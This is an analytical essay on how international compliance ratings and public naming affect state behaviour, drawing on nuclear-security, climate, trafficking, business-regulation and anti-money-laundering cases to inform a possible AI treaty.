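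The lowest-score rule removes the trade-off. Research on institutions offers some support for this approach. The Atlantic Council's *Institutional architecture and prosperity* (2026) argues that a country's weakest institutions hold back its prosperity whatever its strengths elsewhere. It notes that Nigeria and Qatar had similar totals on the Council's Freedom Index for 2024, 50.8 and 49.7, although Nigeria's political institutions were relatively strong and Qatar's political competition was very limited. But the lowest-score rule does not distinguish between kinds of weakness. A fourth state, D, might score 95 on limits, 90 on access and 30 on reporting. The rule gives it 30, ten points below A. The geometric mean also puts it behind A, at 63.5. Both methods therefore rank A, which fails on the treaty's main obligation, above D, which sends in its forms late.

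The obligations in a treaty serve different purposes. Reports and inspections exist to show whether states are keeping the limits, so they have little value if states break those limits anyway. A state that reports a forbidden training run promptly and accurately has still trained the model, and the other parties still face whatever danger led them to forbid it. Averaging also lets a government make up for a breach. Under equal weights, State B could let its limits score fall from 80 to 40 and keep the same average by gaining 20 points each on access and reporting, which may be much easier than giving up the training run.

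The simplest remedy is to take the core prohibition out of the average. A state found to have broken it would receive the lowest grade whatever its other scores, and the compilers would use a weighted sum only for the remaining duties. The IAEA already does something similar with its broader conclusion, which it does not draw for a state that shows signs of undeclared enrichment, even if the state submits its accounts on time.

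### The NTI Nuclear Security Index

The Nuclear Security Index, the most developed index in the nuclear field, uses a weighted sum. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, has published it since 2012 with the research firm Economist Enterprise, formerly the Economist Intelligence Unit. The latest edition, published on 15 September 2026, contains three separate rankings because, according to NTI, a country that has bomb material faces different tasks from one that thieves might carry it through.

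| Ranking | Countries and areas, 2026 | What NTI assesses | Categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft: Secure Materials | 22 with at least 1 kg of weapons-usable material | Protection of the material against theft | All five |
| Theft: Support Global Efforts | 154 with less than 1 kg, or none | Support for nuclear security worldwide | Global norms; domestic commitments and capacity; risk environment |
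| Sabotage: Protect Facilities | 48 with nuclear facilities such as power reactors | Protection of the facilities against sabotage | All five |

The other two categories are quantities and sites, and security and control measures. Each category is made up of many small questions. In the 2020 edition, the ranking of countries with materials had 73 questions, grouped into 21 indicators, according to NTI's *EIU Methodology*. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions where they could, so that a second team would be likely to reach the same answers. In the latest edition, for example, 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require staff to report suspicious behaviour, and 12 require a cybersecurity assessment every year (NTI, 2026).

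The researchers convert the category scores to a scale of 0 to 100, multiply each by its weight and add them up. An international panel of experts advises on the weights, which differ between the rankings. Anyone who disagrees can enter other weights in NTI's data model and see how the positions change. In 2016 NTI also introduced a score simulator, which a government can use to see how a reform would change its score (NTI, *As Final Head of State Nuclear Security Summit Approaches*).

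The researchers work mainly from published laws, regulations and reports, then ask governments to check the data. They do not inspect sites, because no government would show them details such as its locks and guard rosters. NTI assumes that a country with sound rules is more likely to have sound practice at each facility. Gulf News' *UAE jumps to fourth globally in nuclear security ranking* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates raised its score for security and control measures from 66 to 86 between 2023 and 2026, after it tightened its requirements for staff vetting, cybersecurity and other matters. The gain shows that the rules improved, but not whether guards and operators follow them.

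The COVID-19 pandemic tested a similar assumption in public health. In 2019 NTI and Johns Hopkins University published a Global Health Security Index that ranked the United States first of 195 countries in preparedness for epidemics. The United States then reported more deaths from COVID-19 than any other country. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that higher-scoring countries tended to have lower excess mortality, after correcting for under-reporting and the age of the population. Written plans and capacities were therefore of some use in predicting performance across many countries, but could be badly misleading about an individual country.

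The 2020 theft scores also correlate well with the World Bank's measure of regulatory quality, partly because NTI's own risk category includes effective governance and corruption. This overlap makes the correlation weaker evidence that the nuclear index works.

NTI revises its questions for each edition. The questions added in 2026 include whether a country has ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which restricts attacks on nuclear power stations. The United States has not ratified it. NTI rescores earlier editions with the new questions so that a change of method does not look like a decline, as it would in the IAEA's figures for 2024.

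Rescoring cannot fix the rankings when the list of countries changes. The first theft ranking covered 32 countries with materials. By 2018 the list had shrunk to 22 because ten countries had given up all or most of theirs. Hungary and the Czech Republic, second and third in 2012, were among the first to leave the list, because they had removed all or nearly all of the danger. Their departure alone would have lifted Switzerland from fourth to second.

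### What the score measures

In the 2012 edition, the number of American nuclear sites moved the United States from second place to thirteenth. The lower rank makes sense as a measure of risk, since material could go missing from each additional site, but it may seem unfair as a measure of how hard the government tries to protect its material. NTI chose to measure "nuclear security conditions", which include circumstances that a government inherited or cannot control, such as political instability and nearby armed conflict.

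A low score therefore does not mean that a state has broken a treaty. No treaty sets a maximum number of nuclear sites, and the index also covers India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) comes closer to rating compliance, because it compares states' conduct with the individual prohibitions of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It uses the term "compliance" only for states that have joined the treaty and "compatibility" for the rest.

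According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, the United States fell from 76 points to 66 in 2026, the largest drop for any country between two editions. NTI (2026) attributes the fall mainly to the loss of independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses American reactors, after a series of White House orders. Russia dropped seven points to 47, chiefly because it had suspended international cooperation and produced more weapons-usable material. North Korea came last with 25. These scores may be good evidence of growing danger, but to penalise any of the three countries, a treaty body would still need to identify the obligation that country had broken.

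### The Indian critique

India came 28th of 32 in the first edition. Sastry and Nayan (2012) criticised the method in detail in *The Problems with the NTI Ranking on Nuclear Security*. They worked at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA) in New Delhi, which India's defence ministry funds, though they wrote in their own names. They quote NTI's replies to an earlier version of their criticisms.

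They objected first to the penalty for large programmes. India ranked far below Austria, they argued, because it had more material and more sites, and the index took no account of the extra protection that a growing programme normally brings. This is only partly right, since the index has a separate category for protection. They had a stronger case when they asked for the index to single out countries that expand their programmes without improving security, because the total score alone does not distinguish these countries from ones that merely have large programmes.

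The two sides disagreed more deeply about secrecy. NTI wanted governments to publish their security regulations and declare their stocks of bomb material. Sastry and Nayan replied that India, China, Israel and Pakistan kept their stocks secret for deterrence. They added that India had described its regulatory system at international meetings, even though it had not answered NTI's questions. In their view, researchers who lacked information about a country should put it in a separate category instead of ranking it.

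NTI, by contrast, has continued to score secretive governments that do not respond. Its researchers use a substitute measure, such as the sophistication of the armed forces that guard the material, or give a zero. NTI argues that secrecy itself reduces confidence in a country's security. That is a reasonable view of confidence, but a reader cannot tell from a zero whether a country has no rule or has not published it.

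Leaving the gap out of the calculation would be worse. Suppose State A, which scored 40 for limits, had withheld all evidence on them. If the compilers averaged its other two scores, its total would rise from 75.0 to 92.5. A zero for limits would lower it to 61.7. Sastry and Nayan's separate category is the better solution, provided the compilers state why the information is missing. Refusing access that the treaty requires should count heavily against a government, but withholding information that the treaty does not require should not count against it at all.

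Sastry and Nayan suspected that the index promoted an American agenda, and noted that a heading in NTI's report read "Wealthy and Democratic States Score Higher". However, the index has not spared the United States, either in 2012 or in 2026. Their stronger evidence of bias is that countries earned points for supporting the World Institute for Nuclear Security, which NTI had helped to found. NTI answered that it "believes in its mission" and that the institute had the best practices available. Even if this was true, NTI was awarding points for support of an organisation in which it had an interest.

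They also questioned scoring corruption from 0 to 4 but groups seeking nuclear material only from 0 to 2. NTI said that, after long discussion, it had chosen to use existing data from its research partner. Unequal scales distort the total only if the compilers add the raw points without converting them first, in which case corruption can count for twice as much.

A treaty's rating body would face pressure from governments as well as from its founders. NTI calls its index independent, but NTI's *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership* (2026) invited diplomats to a launch held jointly with the British energy department, and the index rates Britain. The index's expert panel included, in a personal capacity, a nuclear security officer for Nigeria's National Security Advisor. There is no sign that either arrangement changed a score. A body whose grades could lead to penalties would still need stricter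 rules about who funds it, who sits on it and who may see the results early.

### Grades against a fixed standard

Climate Action Tracker grades countries instead of ranking them, which avoids much of the argument over positions. Two research organisations, Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, run it. They estimate the emissions a government's targets and policies will lead to and compare them with two benchmarks. One comes from models of how the country could cut emissions at the lowest global cost. The other is the country's "fair share", which depends on views about how much richer countries and larger past emitters owe. The analysts also assess climate finance where it applies, and combine the parts into an overall grade.

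Each grade corresponds to a level of warming that would follow if all governments made a comparable effort.

| Grade | Warming if all governments did the same |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible | Held to 1.5°C |
| Almost sufficient | Below 2°C |
| Insufficient | Below 3°C |
| Highly insufficient | Below 4°C |
| Critically insufficient | Above 4°C |

Suppose the boundaries between a country's grades for a given year are 100, 120, 150 and 190 million tonnes of emissions. If the country is heading for 140 million, its grade is "insufficient", regardless of how its neighbours perform.

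Bands can exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. A country heading for 121 million tonnes gets a lower grade than one heading for 119 million, although the difference may be smaller than the error in the forecast. A country can also cut its emissions from 185 million tonnes to 155 million without leaving its band. Publishing the estimate and its margin of error beside the grade would solve most of these problems.

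The choice of standard is more contentious. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each government set its own target. Governments must submit new targets and pursue measures towards them, but are not legally obliged to reach the targets. A government can thus comply with the agreement and still be rated "critically insufficient", because the analysts have derived a national standard from the agreement's global temperature goal. Reasonable people disagree about what a fair share is, so a government can always dispute a bad grade.

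If a treaty capped training at a stated number of operations, its graders would avoid that dispute over the standard, because the parties would already have agreed on it. Three grades might be enough for the cap itself: the state kept it, the state broke it, or there is too little evidence to judge. The graders would not need to rank compliant states against each other.

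## Whether public ratings change what states do

Even a sound rating might not change what governments do. The effect is hard to test because governments change policy for many reasons at once, and those with bad grades differ from those with good ones in other ways. The best evidence comes from three ratings outside arms control: the US State Department's grades for action against human trafficking, the World Bank's ranking of business regulation, and an intergovernmental blacklist of countries with weak controls on illicit money.

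### Three audiences

A rating cannot force a government to do anything, so any effect has to come from the people who read it.

Domestic critics can use a bad grade against their own government. If they do, newspapers and campaigners should quote it, and governments should respond more where the press is free and voters can remove them. Other governments can use the grade to decide whom to criticise, help or refuse. If they do, it should come up in diplomatic talks or aid decisions, and the states that depend most on those governments should respond most. Investors and banks can use it to judge risk. If they do, they should withdraw money after a bad grade appears, beyond what they had already withdrawn because of the underlying problem.

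Officials may also act before any audience does, because they expect a reaction or because a bad grade hurts their professional pride. A government might change its law even if no investor has moved any money. Finding that ratings affect laws therefore does not by itself show which audience caused the effect.

### Grades and new laws

The US State Department has graded other governments on human trafficking every year since 2001. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst. In 2004 the department added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. The United States can withhold aid from a country with a low grade but rarely has. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Kelley and Simmons tested whether the grades led countries to make all forms of trafficking a crime. They followed up to 160 countries between 2000 and 2011, and 107 of them passed such a law.

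They used a Cox model, which estimates how likely a country is to pass the law in a given year if it has not already done so. The model allowed for civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, laws in neighbouring countries and ratification of the UN trafficking protocol. Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass the law in a given year as countries outside it. If a country outside the report had a 2% chance each year, or about 10% over five years, multiplying the yearly chance by 3.6 would raise the five-year figure to about 31%.

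| Grade | Yearly chance of passing the law, compared with countries outside the report |
| --- | --- |
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

A country's first fall to the watch list or below roughly doubled its chance of legislating in the third year afterwards.

The comparison with countries outside the report is the weaker part of the study. Until 2009 the department included a country only if it had reliable evidence of more than 100 trafficking cases there, so the countries left out may have had less reason to legislate. Comparing graded countries with each other is fairer, and by these figures a Tier 3 country was four to five times as likely to pass the law as a Tier 2 country. But Tier 1 countries also legislated faster than Tier 2 countries. Kelley and Simmons suggest that governments with good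 grades wanted to keep them. The department may also have given Tier 1 to governments already committed to fighting trafficking, which would have legislated anyway.

They looked for signs that the department criticised countries that were about to act, and found no general pattern. Countries with low grades tended to be more corrupt and less free, which should have made legislation less likely. The main results held when they excluded European Union members, the report's first four years, and countries that stayed in Tier 1 or Tier 3 throughout. They still caution that their statistics cannot definitively prove causation.

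Fear of losing aid explains little of the effect, which also appeared among countries that received no American aid. There are some signs of domestic pressure and official pride. In 2004 the Honduran newspaper *El Heraldo* used Honduras's Tier 2 grade to demand better policies, and Pakistan's interior ministry publicly took credit when the country left the watch list.

The World Bank's Doing Business project had published data on business regulation since 2002 but did not rank every country until 2006. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) used this change to test whether ranking countries has an effect beyond that of publishing the data. In 134 countries after 2006, the cost of starting a business was about 5% lower, and the number of procedures about 2% lower, than the previous year's level and the existing trend predicted. They found no clear break in waiting times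 or in the capital founders had to put up.

These effects are modest and pass only a lenient statistical test. Because the Bank began ranking every country at once, there was no unranked group for comparison, and anything else that sped up deregulation after 2006 would look the same in the data. Politicians' statements are more persuasive evidence. Doshi and colleagues collected 51 news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials from 26 countries on the ranking. Half of those countries had publicly committed to reaching a particular rank. Russia's president, for example, had ordered a rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018.

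### Whether investors react

Many of these politicians believed that a better rank would bring in investment. Countries with better ranks attract more of it, but this may only mean that investors like the regulations themselves. To isolate the effect of the rank, Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. Everyone saw the same growth, inflation, unemployment and income figures for an unnamed emerging economy. One group also read that it ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another that it ranked 130th, and a control group saw no rank. All participants then rated how likely they were to recommend investing, on a scale from 1 to 7.

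Investors who saw the rank of 130 scored the country about 1.1 points lower than those who saw 30, and about 1 point lower than the control group. Adjusting for the investors' experience, strategy and similar factors reduced the gap with the control group to 0.6 points and made it statistically uncertain. The rank of 30 gave no clear advantage over no rank. So a bad rank may put investors off more than a good one attracts them. But investors making real decisions have far more information than four figures and a rank, and nobody in the experiment risked money.

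The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) provides a test of public ratings where money is at stake. The G7 created it to set standards against money laundering, and it later added standards against terrorist financing. Its reviewers assess each country's laws and practice. A country with serious weaknesses that promises to fix them goes on what bankers call the grey list, and one that does not cooperate can go on the blacklist. Grey-listing does not itself restrict any transaction. By 2020 the FATF had asked its members to take countermeasures against only two states, Iran and North Korea.

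The political scientist Julia Morse argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks and investors enforce the rules against terrorist financing. They may cut a listed country's access to capital if they trust the assessor and the country competes for their money, which gives its government a reason to comply. She found that listed countries were quicker to criminalise terrorist financing, and that listing between 2010 and 2015 was associated with a fall in cross-border bank liabilities, which are mostly deposits and debt securities.

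The finding about money did not hold up well. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, repeated the analysis and found that it had dropped every observation missing a value for any control variable. This left 656 of 3,288 observations and only 10 of the 47 listed countries. When they ran a simpler model without the controls, the fall still appeared in the small sample but disappeared once they restored all 47 countries. They found no effect on portfolio investment either.

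Without the controls, other differences between countries can hide an effect. But the simpler model gave nearly the same answer as Morse's when both used the small sample, so the choice of countries is more likely than the missing controls to explain the different result. Their test did not address her separate finding about laws.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that grey-listing cuts banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. A comparison of the periods just before and just after the FATF published its decisions also showed a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and only 40% to 70% of the drop reversed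 after a country left the list.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Case-Ruchala and Nance studied the total amount of money held, which may barely change if existing investors stay put while new money slows. Lagarda and Verastegui measured the new money. Their focus on publication dates also helps to separate the effect of the list from that of the weaknesses that put a country on it, although the effect would look smaller if banks had already reacted months earlier, during the review. Their findings are fairly good evidence that listing now hurts some countries financially. They do not show that listing reduces money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui do not claim that it does.

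The average may also have changed over time. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports that listing was associated with worse results on several economic measures, mainly between 2008 and 2015, and with better results on a few measures later. It warns against treating these correlations as effects of the list.

If a government's finance minister thinks that listing will drive banks away, the government has a reason to change the law before they leave, whether or not the minister is right. This would explain how the lists could speed up legislation even if Case-Ruchala and Nance were right about the financial effects of listing. If so, the lists would lose influence once ministers saw listed neighbours borrow as easily as before.

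### Nuclear material and climate policy

Researchers have tested these ratings because each covers many countries and concerns outcomes that outsiders can observe. Kelley and Simmons had 107 new laws to study, whereas the IAEA Board has found only six states non-compliant in its history. Governments also hide weapons programmes, and a finding of non-compliance usually comes with sanctions, negotiations or military threats, so nobody can isolate its effect.

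The results may not transfer well to arms control. A parliament can outlaw trafficking without weakening the country against its rivals, and cutting the paperwork for new firms may even be popular. But a government that gives up bomb material or stops a frontier training run loses something that a rival might keep. The studies also mostly measured changes in law, which are easier to make than changes in conduct.

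The NTI index's list of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material shrank from 32 in January 2012 to 22 in 2018, but the index may not have caused the decline. More than fifty countries had held such material in the early 1990s, so about twenty had given theirs up before the index existed. The United States paid for many of the removals and took back fuel it had supplied. It also hosted the first of four nuclear security summits in April 2010, where leaders announced specific promises in front of each other. At that summit, 21 months before NTI published a ranking, Ukraine promised to remove all its highly enriched uranium by 2012 in return for American help that included a new research facility.

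The summits ended in 2016, but NTI continued to publish new editions of the index, and the list was no shorter in 2026 than in 2018. This suggests that the summits and the money mattered more than the index, although the countries that were easiest to persuade had probably already left the list. The nine nuclear-armed states, for instance, are all still on it, and an offer to take back reactor fuel will not change that. The index may have had more influence on security rules, as with the United Arab Emirates' recent gain, but no study has compared how rated and unrated countries changed their rules.

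In climate policy, five years of poor ratings have had no visible effect on projected warming. Climate Action Tracker reported in November 2026 that global action had "essentially stalled for five consecutive years". It projected warming of 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies, up from 2.6°C in its 2025 report and the same as from 2021 to 2024, according to Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31*. If governments met all their targets for 2030 and 2035, the projection would be 2.6°C, the same as a year earlier, so the new targets they had submitted for 2035 had made no difference to it. Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook for four years* had already found in 2025 that almost none of the 40 governments it analyses had updated their targets for 2030.

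Governments might have done even less without the grades, so the stall does not prove that the grades are useless. The earlier progress is not evidence that the grades worked, either. Projected warming fell by a full degree in the first five years after the Paris Agreement, according to Boston 25 News' *5 years of fighting climate change haven't done much*, but solar and wind power also became much cheaper in that period. Climate Action Tracker was grading governments throughout both periods, so something else must explain most of the difference. Emissions are a hard test for any rating, since cutting them means changing power stations, transport and heating over decades, whereas a trafficking law can pass in one session of parliament.

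### Reforms made for the score

A government that cares about its rank may look for the easiest way to improve it. More than 50 governments set up committees that used the World Bank's Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues found that between 2007 and 2014, countries with such committees made 2.7 reforms a year, against 1.2 in other countries. They also rose about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55. Governments keen on deregulation may be more likely to form a committee, which would explain why they made more reforms. The larger gain per reform suggests that the committees chose changes that the World Bank would count.

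Such changes did not always help businesses. Doshi and colleagues cite research by Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, who compared the Bank's measures of formal law with surveys of firms. Some firms in countries ranked low for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries ranked high. A country could also rise in the rankings without any reform. In 2018 Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa, of the Center for Global Development, calculated that changes in the Bank's method explained most of India's rise from 130th to 100th.

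The FATF's lists attract a similar complaint. In a 2025 study cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while they bear real economic costs. An AI rating that gave points for a chip registration law would invite the same behaviour, because a government could pass the law and never staff the registry.

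Pressure on the people who calculate the score can do more damage. The World Bank suspended Doing Business in August 2020 after finding irregularities in its data. An internal review identified altered figures for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. China was ranked 78th and should have been 85th. In September 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed China's data under pressure from the Bank's leadership while the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. Staff had also altered Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would replace Jordan at the top of a list of most improved countries.

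The Bank ended the series the day it released the report. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and by then headed the International Monetary Fund, denied pressing staff to manipulate data. The Fund's board reviewed the allegations and kept her in office. The damage spread beyond one ranking because the World Economic Forum, the Heritage Foundation and the Fraser Institute also used the indicators in their own indices, as the World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* notes.

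Governments cared about Doing Business, which made it worth manipulating, and the trafficking grades have also been suspected of manipulation. In 2015 the State Department raised Malaysia from Tier 3 to the watch list and upgraded Cuba. The Heritage Foundation's *A Call to Review Evaluation Methods in the Trafficking in Persons Report* describes the speculation about political motives that followed. Malaysia was then negotiating a Pacific trade agreement with the United States, and a new American law made it harder to conclude such a deal with a Tier 3 country. Reuters reported that diplomats had overruled the department's trafficking experts on 14 countries that year. The department denied that politics had played a part.

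### Defiance

Public criticism can also lead a government to change its abuses instead of ending them. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) tracked criticism of 145 countries' human rights records by the United Nations, Amnesty International and the Western press from 1975 to 2000. Criticised governments often improved political rights afterwards, for example by holding elections, but killings and torture mostly continued and sometimes increased. Hafner-Burton suggested that some leaders lacked control over their police and soldiers, while others used terror to cancel out the concessions they had made.

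Critics may also concentrate on countries where violence is already rising, which would make criticism look harmful even if it did some good. Matthew Krain found in 2012 that publicity reduced the severity of genocides and other mass killings by governments. In 2021, Anton Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons re-analysed two prominent studies of the wider claim that governments under pressure over one abuse turn to another, and judged the evidence weak. Kelley and Simmons had a stake in the question, having produced the favourable findings on trafficking grades, but the three are right that a fall in one abuse and a rise in another after criticism do not prove that the government swapped them.

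Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that the effect of public criticism depends on who makes it. Leaders risk less by condemning a rival than a friend, so most criticism comes from rivals. The accused leader can then present it as a foreign attack and win support at home by resisting. Criticism from a friend is harder to dismiss. In 2018, Terman and Erik Voeten found some support for this in a UN procedure in which governments review each other's human rights records. Governments were gentler on their partners but more likely to accept recommendations from them.

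The finding matters for a treaty between rivals, even though states can accept a recommendation without carrying it out, and criticism of human rights differs from a routine grade that every country receives. If Washington gave China a failing grade, Beijing could easily exploit it, as it did the charge of secret nuclear testing. Beijing would find it harder to present the grade as foreign hostility if it came from a body that China had helped to set up and that had also given an American ally a failing grade.

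### Where ratings have moved states

Ratings have worked best when a government could improve its grade by passing a law or changing a procedure. They have also worked better when a bad grade carried a clear stigma, as the watch list did, and when the government either respected the body that gave it or expected someone to withhold money because of it. It also helped if a particular ministry was responsible and could expect another grade the following year. No study has shown that a rating alone persuaded a state to give up a weapon or other capability it considered vital.

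Yearly grades under an AI treaty could plausibly lead states to pass chip registration laws or appoint a national inspectorate sooner, especially states that want foreign investment in data centres. But the evidence gives little reason to expect that a bad grade alone would stop a government from hosting a training run if it believed its rivals were preparing one too.

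## Naming a state and helping it comply

A treaty body that finds a state late or in breach can publicly name the state, help it catch up, or do both. The committee that oversees compliance with the Paris Agreement spent much of 2026 divided over whether to publish names. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-destroying chemicals, governments routinely name late states, but they usually also give them a timetable for catching up, and often money.

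### What the Paris committee can judge

The Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC) has twelve members, two from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the small island states and one from the least developed countries. UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) describes its nature as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Unlike its counterpart under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, it cannot impose penalties.

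A state can bring its own difficulties to the committee. Otherwise the committee opens a case mainly when a state has not submitted a national climate plan (called a nationally determined contribution, or NDC, in the agreement) or a required report on emissions or finance, or has not taken part in a group discussion of its progress. The committee's rules forbid it to assess the content of a plan. It can take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a state's reporting, but only with that state's consent, and in July 2026 members were still working out what counts as significant and persistent.

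Even checking whether a state has submitted a document has produced disputes. According to PAICC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), some members thought that a new plan must run to a later date than the old one, while others thought it could improve on the old one in other ways. They also disagreed about which states count as developed and so must regularly forecast the climate finance they will provide. Some would accept a state's description of itself, while others would use a list attached to the 1992 climate convention.

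A full set of plans would still leave the world far from the agreement's goal. According to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), the UN found that 154 plans would cut global emissions by 6% by 2035, while scientists say that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a cut of about 60% from 2019 levels.

### From 171 missing plans to three names

The latest plans, with targets for 2035, were due on 10 February 2025. Only 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline, according to Carbon Brief's *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*. In April the committee opened 208 cases, 171 on parties without plans and 37 on parties with missing reports. Some parties were in both groups. *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”*, by the American climate policy organisation C2ES, gives the total as 208 parties,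 but the agreement has never had that many.

The committee wrote to the governments concerned, and many explained themselves, citing a lack of money, gaps in emissions data, staff changes, slow approval procedures and armed conflict. Sudan said that civil war had halted its preparations, according to *45 länder saknar fortfarande nya klimatplaner*, a report in the Swedish environmental magazine Miljö & Utveckling. Other governments did not answer.

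| Date | Parties without a new plan | Parties that had not answered | What the committee did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 171 | – | Opened the cases |
| October 2025 | 130 | More than 45 | Sent reminders and consulted four states by video |
| March 2026 | 55 | 28 | Debated naming and sent individual letters |
| July 2026 | 45 | 12 | Debated naming again and invited the 12 to a consultation |
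| October 2026 | About 30 | 3 | Named the three |

The committee slightly reworded its definition of the silent group over time, so the counts in the third column are not strictly comparable. By July the group consisted of states that lacked a plan or a report and had answered none of the committee's notices.

PAICC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) records the first debate on naming, in March. Members considered whether to publish, in July, the names of states that had neither filed nor replied, but they held "divergent views" and put off the decision. They disagreed again in July, according to PAICC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), and agreed to return to the question of naming these states in September, "depending on their response". The committee discusses individual states in private and did not publish the arguments on either side, so outsiders cannot tell who opposed naming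 or why.

In September the members decided to name states that persistently failed to make contact. The committee named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea in a note to its annual report for 2026, as Climate Home News reported and UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs* summarised. It said it was naming them to encourage engagement, and invited all three to a meeting in early 2027 to discuss their difficulties. This was a very gentle form of naming, since the states lost no rights or money and the committee acknowledged that national circumstances might explain such delays.

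### Whether the threat of naming worked

The number of states that had not replied fell at a faster rate once naming was under discussion. It fell by more than a third in the six months before the March meeting, by more than half between March and July, and by three-quarters between July and the annual report. If the states were merely late, the decline would tend to slow, because those that find it easiest to reply should do so first, leaving the hardest cases.

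Replies to the committee also increased. Between its October and March meetings, one state replied about its missing plan and two about missing reports. Between the March and July 2026 meetings, 16 replied about missing plans and three about missing reports.

Individual letters, rather than the prospect of being named, may have prompted the silent states to respond. At the same March meeting, the committee decided to send each of these states a letter asking for information or a consultation, and in July it added a direct invitation. An official who ignores a general reminder may answer a letter that requires a response before a particular meeting. Because the states faced both the letters and the possibility of being named, the timing does not show how much each contributed.

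The annual climate conferences also put pressure on governments to file. The number of missing plans fell most between October 2025 and March 2026, from 130 to 55. That period included the conference in Belém and ended with the first naming debate. By 18 November 2026, during the next conference, 167 parties had filed, according to the COP 31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). That left 27 plans missing. The count comes from a draft that the conference did not adopt (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*). C2ES credits the committee's supportive approach with raising compliance significantly, but does not estimate how many states would have filed anyway.

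Naming also put more pressure on states that had not replied to the committee than on states that were late with their plans. Miljö & Utveckling lists Egypt, Vietnam and Argentina among the world's 40 largest emitters, yet all three were still without new plans when the committee named three other states. The committee left them out because it named only states that had not replied. The easiest way off the list was therefore to reply, which did not guarantee a plan. In July the committee had to write again to states that had missed the filing dates they had promised.

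The rule is defensible for a body whose job is to help, since it can do little for a government that will not talk to it. But a reader of the annual report could easily mistake the three named states for the worst offenders against the climate, when the committee had judged only whether they filed plans and replied. The report would have been more informative if it had listed every missing plan, whether the state had replied, and what date it had promised. This would have revealed no secrets, because the registry of plans is public.

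A fair test would compare states that differed only in whether the committee had threatened to name them. In March 2026, the committee could have sent all 28 silent states the same letter and warned a randomly chosen half that it would name them in July if they did not reply. The other half would have received the warning later. If 12 of the 14 warned states and 5 of the other 14 had replied, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction only about 1% of the time. By July, only 12 states were left, too few for a useful experiment. Even a result of 5 out of 6 against 2 out of 6 would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The test should also count plans filed within a year, since replying is much easier than filing a plan.

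Help can look harmful when the states that receive it are not chosen at random. Of the four states that the committee consulted in October 2025, one had filed its plan by the following March, compared with 75 of all 130 states that had lacked plans. The consultations probably did not slow anyone down, since states that ask for a consultation tend to be the ones in difficulty.

The next plans are due in February 2030, and a review of the committee's procedures is due at the climate conference in November 2027. The parties could use that review to set in advance when the committee will publish names. That would spare its members another year of argument and give states a date to plan for.

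### How the Montreal Protocol handles a late state

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol's compliance procedure provisionally in 1990 and in full in 1992. A state that expects to miss a target despite its best efforts can report itself. The matter can also be raised by another party or by the treaty's secretariat, which compares the figures each state reports with its limits. An Implementation Committee of ten parties examines the case and works out a plan with the state. The full meeting of the parties then adopts a decision that names the state and sets out what it must do.

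Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, used 243.6 tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, in 2002, about ten times its limit. In a 2003 decision, it committed to cutting this to 167 tonnes in 2004, 33 tonnes in 2006 and zero from 2008. Such a plan gives the committee a new number to check each year and makes it harder for a government to keep promising to act soon.

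The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, pays the extra costs developing countries face in complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. It has approved more than $4 billion. To qualify, a developing country had to use less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. Qualifying countries also had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, while developed countries had until 1996.

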